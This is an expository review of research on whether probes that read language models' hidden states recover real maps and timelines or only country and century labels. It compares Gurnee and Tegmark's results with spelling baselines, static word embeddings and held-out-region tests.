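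A probe with a high R² can still make large errors. The typical error is √(1 − R²) times the standard deviation of the true values, or 30% of the standard deviation for world places and 41% for years of death. If, for illustration, the years of death had a standard deviation of 500 years, the probe would typically be off by about 200 years. For New York the typical error is 80% of the standard deviation, so the probe does not do much better than placing every building at the average location.

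Gurnee and Tegmark also report an error measure that accounts for how crowded a region is, because a 500 km error matters more on the American East Coast than in Siberia. For each place, they calculate the share of other places that the probe puts closer to that place's true position than it puts the place itself. With the 70B model, this share averages 7% for the world and 26% for New York, compared with 50% for random predictions.

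### What a nonlinear probe adds

A model could encode a year in a form that no weighted sum can recover. Suppose each hidden state consisted of two numbers and the year depended only on the distance from the origin, so that (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) all represented 1900 and points twice as far out represented 1950. A linear probe would fail, but a small neural network could learn to compute the distance.

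Gurnee and Tegmark also trained MLP probes with 256 hidden units, which never improved R² by more than 0.02 over the linear probes in any model or dataset. They take this as strong evidence that models represent space and time linearly, or at least that a linear formula can decode them. The weaker claim is safer because the MLP probes may miss information in the hidden states. For headlines in the 7B model, the MLP probe scored 0.467 and the linear probe 0.564, even though the MLP could have learned something very close to the linear formula. It was probably overfitting, so its score is not an upper limit on what the hidden states contain. A small gain can also matter when R² is already high. An increase from 0.911 to 0.926 removes about a sixth of the squared error.

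Xia, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*, found much larger gaps. They placed 1,024 invented locations at random on a 100 by 100 km map and further trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on sentences giving the distance and compass direction between pairs of locations, but never their coordinates. The names were arbitrary identifiers, so a probe could not guess a position from the spelling. Where the table gives two R² values, they are for the east–west and north–south coordinates.

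| What the probe reads | R², linear | R², nonlinear | Average error, linear | Average error, nonlinear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Position of a named location | 0.97, 0.99 | 1.00, 1.00 | 5.0 km | 1.2 km |
| Current position along a route | 0.68, 0.69 | 0.99, 0.99 | 18.7 km | 3.0 km |
| Distance between two locations | 0.20 | 1.00 | 17.9 km | 0.9 km |

Only the first row concerns an attribute of a name. The linear probe does well there, although its error is four times as large. Part of that difference may come from the fitting, because the linear probe had no penalty on large weights and only about 920 training names for hidden states of 896 numbers. The second row concerns a position that the model has to work out from the directions it has read so far, not a stored fact about an entity.

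The third row looks like the worst failure but says little about how the model encodes positions. The distance between two points is

√((x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²)

which is not a linear function of the coordinates. A linear probe on the two hidden states would fail even if each contained its coordinates in perfectly linear form.

Xia and colleagues also trained a second model only to answer questions about distances and directions, not to predict the names in the questions. Its distance estimates had an average error of 0.003%, compared with 0.11% for the first model. Yet a nonlinear probe recovered its locations poorly, with R² of 0.46 and 0.53. Apparently, a model can answer spatial questions very well even when these probes can't read coordinates at the name, so a poor probe result doesn't show that a model lacks spatial knowledge.

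### Prompts and spelling

Gurnee and Tegmark tested whether the text before a name affects what a probe can read. Asking for the latitude and longitude first made almost no difference for Llama-2-70B, and neither did mentioning that a place was in New York. This fits the idea that a model adds an entity's location regardless of what the text is about.

Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the probes' R² by a surprising amount. Kukreja and colleagues found that an irrelevant sentence barely changes enrichment, so nonsense may disturb a model in a way that ordinary text does not. Writing names in capitals also lowered R², though less, probably because capitals interfere with assembling words from tokens. For headlines, probes worked better on the hidden state at an added full stop than at the last word.

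A place's name can also reveal its location. About a quarter of the world places originally ended in a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". Gurnee and Tegmark changed these to the form "Iowa's Dallas County" so that the probe would not read the token *Iowa*, but attention can still carry the information to the last token. Many other names contain hints such as a typically Spanish or Japanese spelling.

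Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how far such hints go by predicting the coordinates from the letters alone, using counts of sequences of two to four characters. This gave an R² of 0.61 for the world, 0.46 for the United States and 0.33 for New York. Garg then computes how much of the remaining distance to a perfect score the published probe covers:

(R² of the probe − R² from spelling) / (1 − R² from spelling)

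For world places in the 70B model, this value is (0.911 − 0.61) / 0.39, or 77%. The lowest value for world and United States places is 63%, so the hidden states contain far more information about these places than the spelling of their names does.

For New York, however, the published scores fall within or below the 95% confidence interval for the spelling score, which runs from 0.29 to 0.37. The probes may have picked up little more than the borough names and numbers in the place names. Gurnee and Tegmark had suggested that sufficiently large models might form detailed maps of single cities, because the large model did relatively well on New York. Garg's result removes most of the support for this suggestion.

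Work on Los Angeles also suggests that models need special training to represent the layout of a city. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) trained MLP probes to predict coordinates from models' hidden states for descriptions of locations. The probes' error was lower for models tuned on location than for the same models without tuning. When the researchers grouped the untuned models' hidden states by similarity, the groups were scattered almost randomly over the map.

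Spelling is the simplest source of clues to a place's location, but word associations also carry some geographic information. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) finds that the static embeddings of eastern places lie closer to those of British spellings such as *organising*.

### Larger models and uneven maps

Earlier work had found much less geographic information in language models. In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) probed BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 for the coordinates of 3,527 large cities. The average error was between 2,500 and 5,000 km, which is roughly accurate enough to identify a city's continent. Compared with a probe trained on shuffled coordinates, the linear probe reduced the error by 36% for GPT-2 and 55% for the larger BERT. The reduction was 50% for Word2Vec, a set of static word embeddings. Larger versions of BERT and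 RoBERTa did better than smaller ones.

The contrast with Llama-2 comes partly from the units. If the longitudes of the world places had a standard deviation of 70 degrees, an R² of 0.911 would mean a typical error of about 21 degrees, or 2,300 km at the equator. Liétard and colleagues also trained on fewer names and averaged the last four layers instead of looking for the best one.

*On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) made a fairer comparison by probing about ten model families on Gurnee and Tegmark's dataset of world places. Even tiny models produced a recognisable map, and R² rose consistently with size. The largest BERT, with 336 million parameters, did as well as a Pythia model three times its size. These results show that small models encode more geography than the 2021 results suggested.

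Larger models also have longer hidden states, which give a probe more weights to fit. To check whether this explains the improvement, Godey and colleagues joined each hidden state to a copy of itself, and the scores fell slightly. This is a weak test, because a copy adds no new directions for a probe to use. The gap between Llama-2 and Pythia models of nearly the same size is better evidence that the content of the hidden states matters.

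Accuracy differs greatly between regions. Pythia-1B does worst in Oceania, South Asia and South America, and best around the latitudes of Europe and North America. Larger models have lower errors on every continent, but their errors are more unequal. Godey and colleagues measured this with the Gini coefficient, which adds up the differences in error between all pairs of countries and divides by the number of countries times their total error. For example, if one country's error falls from 4 to 2 and another's from 2 to 0.5, both improve, but the coefficient rises from 0.17 to 0.30.

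They attribute the inequality to the training data. In a sample of Pythia's training text, countries whose names appear more often tend to have smaller errors, though the correlation is weak and not significant for the smallest model. A place's population does not seem to correlate with the error. The probe's training set, which takes its places from English Wikipedia, may also contribute. For instance, it includes more railway stations in the United Kingdom than in any other country. A probe fitted mostly to well-covered regions could do badly elsewhere even if the model represented all regions equally well.

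Longitude also causes problems in the Pacific, where it jumps from 180 to −180 degrees, so two neighbouring islands can have values almost 360 degrees apart. A probe that treats longitude as a straight scale gets a large error if it places them side by side. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) therefore analyses longitude as a circle. It recovers approximate dates and coordinates from newer embedding models such as voyage-3-large, which turn a whole text into one vector.

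Outside researchers cannot probe the hidden states of closed models, but they can test the models' answers. In *GPSBench* (2026), which asks models to identify places from coordinates, GPT-5.1 got the country right 81% of the time and the city 13%. Gemini-2.5-Pro reached 97% and 23%, and the small open model Qwen3-8B reached 59% and 1%. This task is the reverse of reading coordinates from the hidden states at a place's name, so it does not measure what a probe would find there. But the results show the same pattern of good coarse location and poor detail in much newer models.

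### A few directions, fitted to the model's own answers

The probes of Gurnee and Tegmark use every number in the hidden state. Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, asked how few directions are enough. They used partial least squares, which looks for directions along which the hidden states and the target vary together. For a single target such as birth year, with all averages subtracted, it works as follows:

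1. Give each number in the hidden state a weight proportional to its covariance with the target. In matrix form, the weights are w₁ ∝ Xᵀy, where X holds the hidden states and y the target.
2. Compute each entity's score along this direction, t₁ = Xw₁.
3. Subtract from X everything that t₁ predicts, and repeat to get w₂, w₃ and so on.
4. Predict the target from the first *k* scores with an ordinary regression.

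The more common method, principal component analysis (PCA), picks the directions in which the hidden states vary most, whatever they encode. In Gurnee and Tegmark's data, the first few directions mostly separate types of entity, so a probe needs many more to read coordinates and dates. Heinzerling and Inui report that PCA needs 50 to 100 directions where partial least squares needs two to 17.

Researchers asked Llama-2-13B questions such as "In what year was Karl Popper born?" for 1,000 popular entities per attribute. They fitted linear probes to the 5,120-dimensional hidden state at the last token of the name, about 30% of the way through the layers. Using seven directions in this hidden state, they predicted birth year with an R² of 0.91. Death year, population, latitude and longitude all reached at least 0.79, but elevation reached only 0.43. With shuffled targets or random vectors, the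 method found no predictive directions.

The method combines the seven directions into one, and the final prediction is a weighted sum that depends on the hidden state only along that direction. Using seven directions therefore does not mean that the model needs seven dimensions to store a birth year.

The target in this experiment was the year Llama-2 gave, correct or not. Suppose three people were born in 1900, 1920 and 1940, but a model gives 1900, 1940 and 1920. A probe that predicts these answers perfectly has an R² of 1 against the model's answers and 0 against the truth. A probe trained on true dates can therefore fail because the model is wrong about many people, even if the model encodes its mistaken dates perfectly linearly.

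Using the model's answers as the probe's targets removes this ambiguity, much as measuring faithfulness does for LREs. The probe only has to predict the model's answer, so factual errors by the model cannot alone explain the low score for elevation. The model may compute an elevation only in later layers, or may not encode it linearly. Similarly, the 0.91 for birth year does not show that the model's birth years are correct. That score is also not comparable with the 0.835 for year of death, because the people, the target and the range of years all differ.

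Heinzerling and Inui also put "In what year was" before the name, so the model can already prepare a date when it reaches *Popper*, while Gurnee and Tegmark got their main results from names alone. Heinzerling and Inui found that shifting hidden states along these directions changes the year the model gives, which is evidence that the model uses the directions and not just that a probe can decode years from them.

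### Whether the scale is even

A single direction can read a year well even if the years do not lie on a straight line in the space of hidden states. If they did, the only feature a linear formula could read from this line would be the year itself, apart from a change of units. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, looked for others in Llama-2-7B using two of the Gurnee and Tegmark datasets. The method fits the probe's weights w and the feature f at the same time, by minimising

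sum of (f(zᵢ) − w·xᵢ − b)² + penalties

where xᵢ is a hidden state and zᵢ the true date or location. Each f must have a variance of 1, since a constant would otherwise fit perfectly, and must be uncorrelated with the features already found.

For release dates, the most readable feature is almost exactly the year. Other features of the date are also readable, so the years lie on a curve. Combinations of the five most readable features roughly separate the decades, with R² between 0.34 and 0.44. For American places, the best feature is more readable than either latitude or longitude, and combinations of the 32 most readable pick out many individual states. Latitude and longitude are therefore convenient for people but not necessarily the quantities that the model encodes most clearly. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues,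 2026) traces such smooth curves to regularities in word co-occurrence.

The spacing along a curve can also be uneven, with large values closer together than small ones. In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) tested this first with groups of written numbers around 100, 1,000, 10,000 and so on. They projected the hidden states onto one direction and measured β, the factor by which the gap between neighbouring groups grows. β is 10 on an even scale, where each gap is ten times the one before, and 1 on a logarithmic scale, where all gaps are equal.

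With PCA, β was between 0.54 and 1.33 in the five models that kept the numbers roughly in order. AlQuabeh and colleagues describe the models with higher values as closer to linear spacing, but 1.33 is much closer to a logarithmic scale than to an even one. With partial least squares, β was higher in most models and reached about 15 in Mistral-7B. Partial least squares chooses its direction to match the target values, so it can even out a compressed scale, and so can a ridge probe. A high R² therefore doesn't show how evenly the model itself spaces the values.

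Some of this compression may come from the length of the numbers. A number's digit count grows with its logarithm, so a model that tracked only length would seem to have a logarithmic scale. In Pythia-2.8B, random letter strings of matching lengths gave a β of 0.53, compared with 0.54 for numbers.

The evidence for attributes of entities is weaker. AlQuabeh and colleagues also fitted partial least squares to the birth years of celebrities, using only people whose birth year the model gave correctly, and divided the years into four groups. In Llama-3.1-8B, the fitted direction ordered birth years well, with a rank correlation of 0.84, and each gap between neighbouring groups was about half the one before. However, four groups leave only three gaps for estimating two constants. If the groups contained equal numbers of people, the recent ones probably covered fewer years, so the gaps would shrink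 even if the model spaced years evenly. In the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, the direction did not put birth years in order. For population, the order was too weak in both models to estimate the spacing.

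## Whether the probe reads a map or a list of countries and centuries

A probe can predict latitudes accurately even if a model's hidden states contain no latitudes. Gurnee and Tegmark describe how this could happen if a model encodes only which country each place is in, with a separate direction in the hidden state for every country. A probe fitted to true latitudes can then give each country's direction a weight equal to that country's average latitude, which puts every place at the centre of its country. The result looks like a world map, but the layout of the countries comes from the researchers' labels, not the model.

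### Six cities in three countries

In the invented example below, the hidden state has three numbers, one for each country, so a probe gets the same input for Oslo and Bergen. The best weights are the average latitudes of each country's cities.

| City | Hidden state | True latitude | Prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oslo | (1, 0, 0) | 59.9 | 60.15 |
| Bergen | (1, 0, 0) | 60.4 | 60.15 |
| Rome | (0, 1, 0) | 41.9 | 43.7 |
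| Milan | (0, 1, 0) | 45.5 | 43.7 |
| Nairobi | (0, 0, 1) | −1.3 | −2.65 |
| Mombasa | (0, 0, 1) | −4.0 | −2.65 |

The squared errors total about 10, compared with about 4,250 for always guessing the overall mean, so R² is about 0.998. But nothing in these hidden states indicates that Norway is north of Italy. If the researcher had mistakenly given the Norwegian cities Kenyan latitudes, the probe would have fitted just as well. R² also depends very little on the order of cities within each country. A probe that swapped the two cities in each country would still score 0.990.

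Testing the probe on new names from the same countries does not reveal the problem. Naples would also have the hidden state (0, 1, 0), and the probe would place it less than three degrees too far north. The problem shows up when a whole country is left out of the fit. Without Italian cities, the second number is always 0 and gets no weight, so the probe gives Rome and Milan the average of Norway and Kenya, 28.75. It would give Iceland the same latitude. If the model encoded latitude itself, the probe could place Italian cities correctly without being fitted on any.

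Some studies make the country even easier for a probe to read. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* includes the country's name in the inputs of one of its datasets, as in "Manhattan, United States".

### Leaving out countries, centuries and kinds of place

Gurnee and Tegmark ran this test on all six of their datasets. They left out one country, US state, New York borough, century, decade or year at a time, fitted a probe to the rest, and applied it to the block they had left out. They also did this with types of entity, such as all natural places. For Llama-2-70B, the table gives the share of other items that the probe puts closer to an item's true position than it puts the item itself. Random predictions would give 0.5.

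| Dataset | Block included | Block left out | Type included | Type left out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World places | 0.071 | 0.164 | 0.113 | 0.147 |
| US places | 0.121 | 0.188 | 0.173 | 0.203 |
| New York places | 0.262 | 0.433 | 0.266 | 0.322 |
| Historical figures | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.149 | 0.149 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.105 | 0.122 | 0.159 | 0.271 |
| Headlines | 0.182 | 0.200 | 0.144 | 0.219 |

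For world places, the error more than doubles when the place's country is missing from the probe's training data, but it stays far below 0.5. A list of unrelated countries can't explain an error that low. According to Gurnee and Tegmark, the probe tends to place a missing country in the right direction from the centre of the data but at the wrong absolute position. They regard this as weak evidence that the model has its own coordinates and that the probe memorises how to convert them to latitude and longitude.

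They also point out that the test leaves a gap, because a model could have features for regions that are larger than a country or cross borders. If Italy is left out of the training data, the probe can still learn a sensible weight for a Mediterranean feature from Spain and Greece, and that weight places Rome near them. The same applies to time. Leaving out a century reduces the probe's accuracy by almost nothing, because the neighbouring centuries contain plenty of clues. Somebody who died in 1805, for example, shares wars, titles and occupations with people who died in 1795.

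Leaving one type of entity out of the probe's training data tests whether the model uses one direction for the latitudes of cities and another for those of lakes. Separate directions are unlikely, because probes trained on some types mostly work on others. But a probe that reads a list of countries would also pass this test if cities and lakes share the same country features. Christ and colleagues found that GPT-J seems to share these features between cities and landmarks. The larger error for songs, films and books seems to come from a constant offset in the predicted dates, because the probe still ranks the items well by date.

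New York is the only dataset where leaving out a block brings the error close to chance, which fits the other evidence that models know little about the layout of individual cities. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* also tests gaps within cities, by training models to describe a location from its coordinates, using Airbnb listings in Los Angeles and London, and withholding whole regions. Models given the coordinates as text were generally best at reproducing descriptions of places in the training data. In the withheld regions, models did better with a continuous numerical encoding of the location, so good recall of known places is a poor guide to how well a model fills in the gaps between them.

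### Geography in word statistics

Researchers recovered maps from text long before large language models. In *Language encodes geographical information*, Louwerse and Zwaan (2009) used newspaper texts to measure how similar the contexts of the 50 largest US cities are. They then placed similar cities close together, and the resulting positions correlated with the true longitudes and latitudes. Simply counting which city names appear together also worked. Godey and colleagues mention that Louwerse and Benesh (2012) predicted the coordinates of places in Middle-earth from word co-occurrences in *The Lord of the Rings*.

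Similarities alone cannot determine a map's orientation, because turning the map upside down leaves all the distances unchanged. Gatti and colleagues (2022) note in *Spatial representations without spatial computations* that the earlier work could not distinguish latitude from longitude or north from south. A probe gets the orientation from its labels, so an upright map is not evidence that the model itself distinguishes north from south.

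Karkada and colleagues explain mathematically why word statistics contain so much geography. Their theory concerns static word embeddings, in which the dot product of two word vectors approximates how much more often the words occur together than chance would predict:

log( P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)) )

Here P(i, j) is the probability that words i and j appear close together in a text, and P(i) and P(j) are their separate probabilities. Karkada and colleagues prove that if this quantity depends only on the distance between the places named, and the places are evenly spaced, then the main directions in which the word vectors vary are waves across the map. The slowest wave can rise steadily from one end to the other, so it gives a rough coordinate, and faster waves add detail. A linear probe that uses the *r* slowest waves can reach a squared error that shrinks at least as fast as 1/*r* for a timeline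 and 1/√*r* for a two-dimensional map. Halving this bound takes about twice as many waves for years but four times as many for places.

Real places are not evenly spaced, so the researchers computed the predicted waves numerically for the 48 contiguous US states. The predictions agreed well with word embeddings and with a language model's internal vectors. The patterns also don't depend on a few particular word pairs. When the researchers deleted all co-occurrences between months, the months still formed a circle in the right order, because seasonal words such as *ski* and *beach* carry the same information. The researchers expect something similar for geography.

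This theory contains no country labels, so word associations can produce a smooth map, and a probe that succeeds on static word embeddings is not necessarily reading a list of countries. Whether a vector contains a map or a list is a separate question from whether it contains more than word associations.

### How far static vectors go

*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) examines word associations by fitting the same kind of probe to static word vectors, averaged over the words in each name from Gurnee and Tegmark's datasets. For the coordinates of world places, R² was 0.50 with GloVe embeddings, 0.56 with Word2Vec and 0.59 with fastText. For year of death, it was between 0.42 and 0.57. The published scores for Llama-2-7B are 0.88 for coordinates and 0.79 for year of death.

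Static vectors explain about half of the variance without processing context. Some of this probably comes from words in the names themselves, such as "Iowa" in "Iowa's Dallas County". For world places, averaged word vectors do no better than Garg's predictions from spelling, which reached 0.61.

Averaging word vectors also gives every Dallas County the same vector. Barenholtz therefore tried Wikipedia2Vec, which has a fixed vector for each Wikipedia article's subject as well as for each word. The table compares the methods on places and people that have their own vector. Paired R² values for places are for latitude and longitude.

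| Probe fitted to | Places, R² | Places, median error | Year of death, R² | Year of death, median error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of word vectors | 0.61, 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, vector of the entity | 0.79, 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77, 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89, 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

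The entity vectors do about as well as Llama-2-7B on year of death, and the small difference in R² could be due to chance. On places, they match Pythia-2.8B in R² but fall clearly short of Llama-2-7B. R² understates the language models' advantage. Pythia's median error is half that of the entity vectors despite the equal R², so its predictions must be closer most of the time but occasionally miss by a very long way, perhaps because it confuses places with similar names.

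The comparison favours the entity vectors in two ways. They start from a known identity, whereas a language model has to infer which place or person a name refers to. They also come from Wikipedia, which is the source of the place data. Barenholtz accepts both points and presents the vectors as an existence proof rather than a fair competitor. They show that fixed word associations can support most of the probe's accuracy once the entity has been identified, but not that Llama-2 gets its accuracy this way.

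Most of the language models' gain over static embeddings must come from the layers above the starting vectors, rather than from combining the pieces of a name. When Barenholtz averaged the starting vectors of all the tokens in a name, Llama-2-7B and Pythia-2.8B did only about as well as the static embeddings.

### Sorting into countries and ordering within them

To see what the extra accuracy consists of, Barenholtz computed how well a predictor would do if given only the true country of each place. Assigning each place its country's average coordinates gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, well above any language model. Using only the century in which somebody died gives almost 1.00. The invented example with six cities was therefore fairly close to the real data.

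Actual vectors group cities by country. Liétard and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between pairs of cities, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. In Word2Vec it averages 0.51 within a country and 0.24 between countries, while in GPT-2 the averages are almost the same, 0.90 and 0.89. The vectors also contain some information about how countries are arranged. Given the vectors of two countries, a small neural network could tell whether they share a border with 85% accuracy for Word2Vec and 87% for the larger BERT, where guessing gives about 50%.

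Probes fitted to the whole world order places within a country poorly. After each country's average is removed, the correlation between predicted and true latitude is 0.35 for Llama-2-7B, 0.20 for Pythia-2.8B and 0.06 for GloVe. Within centuries, the correlation for year of death is at most 0.12. *Concept Incongruence* (2025) also finds that a Llama model encodes dates coarsely. It trained separate probes to predict whether a person was alive or dead in a given year, for 60 years around the person's death, and found no linearly separable encoding of whether the person was alive.

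However, weak order within groups does not always point to a list. Two people who died in the same century differ so little, on a scale of nearly 2,800 years, that even a blurred timeline would hardly put them in order. Suppose a probe is well calibrated and its errors are the same size everywhere, with no special role for countries or centuries. The correlation within groups should then be

r = √( R²w / (R²w + 1 − R²) )

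where w is the share of the variance that lies within groups. This share is 0.004 for centuries, about 0.04 for latitude within countries and about 0.03 for longitude. With an R² of 0.78 for Llama-2-7B's years of death, the formula gives √(0.0031 / 0.2231), or 0.12. The table sets such expected values beside the correlations that Barenholtz measured.

| Probe fitted to | Year within century, expected / measured | Latitude within country, expected / measured | Longitude within country, expected / measured |
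| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GloVe | 0.06 / 0.05 | 0.19 / 0.06 | 0.18 / 0.05 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.10 / 0.10 | 0.34 / 0.20 | 0.32 / 0.12 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.12 / 0.12 | 0.48 / 0.35 | 0.42 / 0.23 |

For years of death, the measured values are almost exactly those of a blurred timeline, so they give no reason to think that the model groups people by century. For places, all the measured values are lower than a blurred map would produce, so the probes seem to pull places towards the centre of their country. Misplacing whole countries can't explain the shortfall, because it would make the expected correlations even higher.

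Barenholtz also removed country membership from the hidden states. He predicted each hidden state from the country alone, subtracted the prediction, and fitted a new probe to what was left. R² fell to 0.01 or less for latitude and longitude in both language models, and removing the century did the same for year of death.

A perfect map would also produce a near-zero R², so this result does little to show whether the probe reads a map or a list. If a hidden state contained the exact latitude, subtracting each country's average would leave −0.25 for Oslo, +0.25 for Bergen and −1.8 for Rome. These remainders would rank the cities within each country perfectly but explain almost none of the variance between cities in different countries. In the real data, the remainders could explain at most 3% to 4% of the variance.

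After the differences between countries were removed, the new probe's correlation within countries in Llama-2-7B rose from 0.35 to 0.55 for latitude and from 0.23 to 0.53 for longitude. If the model encoded only which country each place is in, the new probe could not have ordered places within a country. The correlation probably rose because a probe for the whole world is fitted mainly to separate countries, which account for nearly all the variance. Without those differences, the new probe can fit the variation within countries. The model therefore encodes more local order than the first probe recovers, at least partly along other directions.

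Simple word associations, like those in static embeddings such as GloVe, account for some of this local order within countries but not most of it. When Barenholtz removed the part of the remaining hidden states that GloVe could predict, the correlations for Llama-2-7B fell to 0.46 and 0.39. Removing a random part of the same size lowered them only to 0.54 and 0.52.

Gurnee and Tegmark's US dataset supports the same conclusion. All of its places are in one country, so country membership can't help, yet probes fitted to them alone still worked well. The same objection applies to states, though, since state membership might explain much of this result. Nobody seems to have published the score for predicting each place's location as the average for its state, and Barenholtz did not test this dataset.

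### Continents and periods missing from the fit

Leaving out one country still leaves its neighbours in the data, so Barenholtz made the test harder by leaving out a whole continent at a time. For every representation, the predicted coordinates were then less accurate than the overall mean. For Llama-2-7B, R² fell from 0.89 to −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. For the entity vectors, it was −0.03 for latitude and −0.68 for longitude. When the Americas were left out, Llama-2-7B's median error in longitude was 152 degrees, slightly worse than GloVe's.

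A negative score here is less damning than it sounds. Always guessing the average of the other continents would also score below zero, because leaving out a continent shifts that average away from the right answer. The size of the errors also depends on what the probe has to extrapolate. Without the Americas, its training data includes hardly any places in the far west. Asian latitudes mostly overlap with those of other continents, and the median latitude error for Llama-2-7B rose only from about 3 degrees for all places to 6.5 for Asia when Asia was left out.

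Still, a model with straight coordinate axes should have done far better. The result counts against the simplest kind of map, in which longitude changes evenly along a single direction around the world.

A probe's errors on missing countries are compatible with a curved map of the kind that Karkada and colleagues derive. Suppose a model stores a position x between −1 and 1 as sin(90° × x), and a researcher fits a linear probe using only the points −0.5, 0 and 0.5. The stored values there are −0.71, 0 and 0.71, so a weight of 0.71 gives perfect predictions. At x = 1 the stored value is 1, and the probe predicts 0.71. It gets the direction right but not the distance, much as Gurnee and Tegmark saw with missing countries. The error in this example is small, but if the stored value oscillates faster as x changes, a probe can fail completely outside the region where it was fitted.

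Leaving out periods hurt the predictions less. Barenholtz divided the years of death into five roughly equal blocks and left out one at a time. R² was 0.19 for Llama-2-7B and 0.11 for Pythia-2.8B, but negative for all the static vectors, including the entity vectors that had matched Llama-2-7B in the ordinary test. For people who died between 1600 and 1814, the median error was 97 years for Llama-2-7B, about the same as its usual 101, and 183 years for GloVe. Guessing the average of the other four periods would probably miss by more than 200 years. The probe on Llama-2-7B can therefore place people fairly well in a two-century gap in its training data, which it could not do if it had learned only a list of unrelated centuries.

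### What remains in dispute

These results show that Llama-2-7B contains more than a list of countries and centuries, because order persists both within countries and across missing periods. It also contains more than averages of static word vectors, since its median error for places is about a quarter of theirs. The results do not show whether the model contains a curved, continuous map or a set of overlapping regions of different sizes. They also do not show whether its advantage over the word vectors comes from better word associations or from something different in kind.

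Gurnee and Tegmark's own conjecture is similar to the idea of overlapping regions. They suspect that the model represents each place as a weighted mix of nearby reference points at several scales, which together form a hierarchical mesh. With enough reference points, such a mesh is hard to distinguish from a continuous map. Larger models may have finer meshes. The strongest claims about maps concern models such as Llama-2-70B, while Barenholtz tested no model larger than 7B parameters.

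The public dispute is partly about what counts as a "world model". Gurnee and Tegmark call their findings basic ingredients of one, but say that static coordinates are not a causal model of the world. Gary Marcus, in *muddles about models* (2023), objects that correlating with location is no substitute for a map, and that nobody with a real map would put dozens of American cities in the Atlantic. Barenholtz argues that accurate decoding is not enough to establish that language models have internal maps, though he does not claim that they lack them.

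The misplaced cities are weaker evidence than Marcus suggests. When the hidden state contains little information about an obscure town, a least-squares probe gives it a longitude between the true one and the average of all places, which for an American town is often in the ocean. The same would happen under the list hypothesis if the hidden state left it unclear whether a town was American or British. A dot in the Atlantic may therefore reflect a lack of information about the town rather than an encoded location at sea.

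Transformers can learn a map when their training requires one. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) trained small models from scratch on geometric questions about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two of them. The cities appeared only as arbitrary codes, with no country names or ordinary text, so the models had no word associations to draw on. A linear probe could still read the cities' coordinates from most of the models. In a model trained on angles, nearby cities first formed clusters, and a map emerged later as the model's answers improved.

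The shape of the encoding depended strongly on the training questions. Training on distances produced thread-like structures, and training on compass directions produced scattered clusters. The probes projected these different shapes onto similar-looking maps, which is why Park warns that linear probing finds only what researchers look for. In a model trained on seven kinds of question at once, the main directions of variation, found without labels, showed a recognisable world map.

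Even that map did not extend reliably to new places. Park invented 100 cities in the Atlantic, called them Atlantis, and trained the seven-task model further on questions about them. After training on angles, the model could also use the new cities in the other kinds of question, but after training on distances it could use them only for distances.

Marcus holds that a model of the world must be able to support new inferences of this sort. He quotes a test suggested by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, in which someone asks the language model for the distance between a city that the probe wrongly puts in the Atlantic and a city that it places correctly. If the answer does not match the distance between the probe's positions for the two cities, the model is not computing distances from the coordinates that the probe reads. Davis said he would bet at very long odds that the model does not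 compute distances this way.

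## Attributes that can be read but that the model does not use

Davis's bet is about whether a language model uses the attributes that can be read from it. A model might answer a question about the distance from Chicago to Dallas by recalling a sentence from its training text, even if a probe could read both cities' coordinates from its hidden states. Researchers who studied grammar in older, smaller models faced the same problem, and used experiments to distinguish several ways in which successful decoding can mislead.

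### Labels that mean nothing

A probe has its own weights, so some of its accuracy may come from its training and not from the hidden states. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this effect in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to read each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the vectors of the early language model ELMo. They then created a control task by randomly assigning one of the 45 labels to each word in the vocabulary, so that "dog" might count as a preposition wherever it occurred, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

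A linear probe got 97.2% of the real labels right and 71.2% of the random ones, a selectivity of 26 points. A probe with one hidden layer got 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The nonlinear probe's accuracy on real labels is weak evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech, because the probe does almost as well on random labels, which ELMo cannot have learned.

Probes can learn random labels only because the same words occur in the training and test sentences. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table would solve this control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels drops substantially when a random model replaces the trained one, so this accuracy depends on the vectors as well as the probe. Control tasks nevertheless remain a standard baseline, and the interpretability survey *Understanding AI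 from the Inside* (2026) presents them as one.

Studies of named entities avoid the problem of memorised labels by testing the probe on names it was not trained on, for which it cannot predict random labels better than chance. Both checks show only whether the information comes from the hidden states, not whether the model uses it.

### Properties that training never required

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) asked whether a network encodes only what its task requires. They trained small networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In one version, every training sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help. Small nonlinear probes could still read the tense of new sentences from the networks' vectors with up to 83% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Probe accuracy was almost the same for networks trained on the same amount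 of text in mixed tenses.

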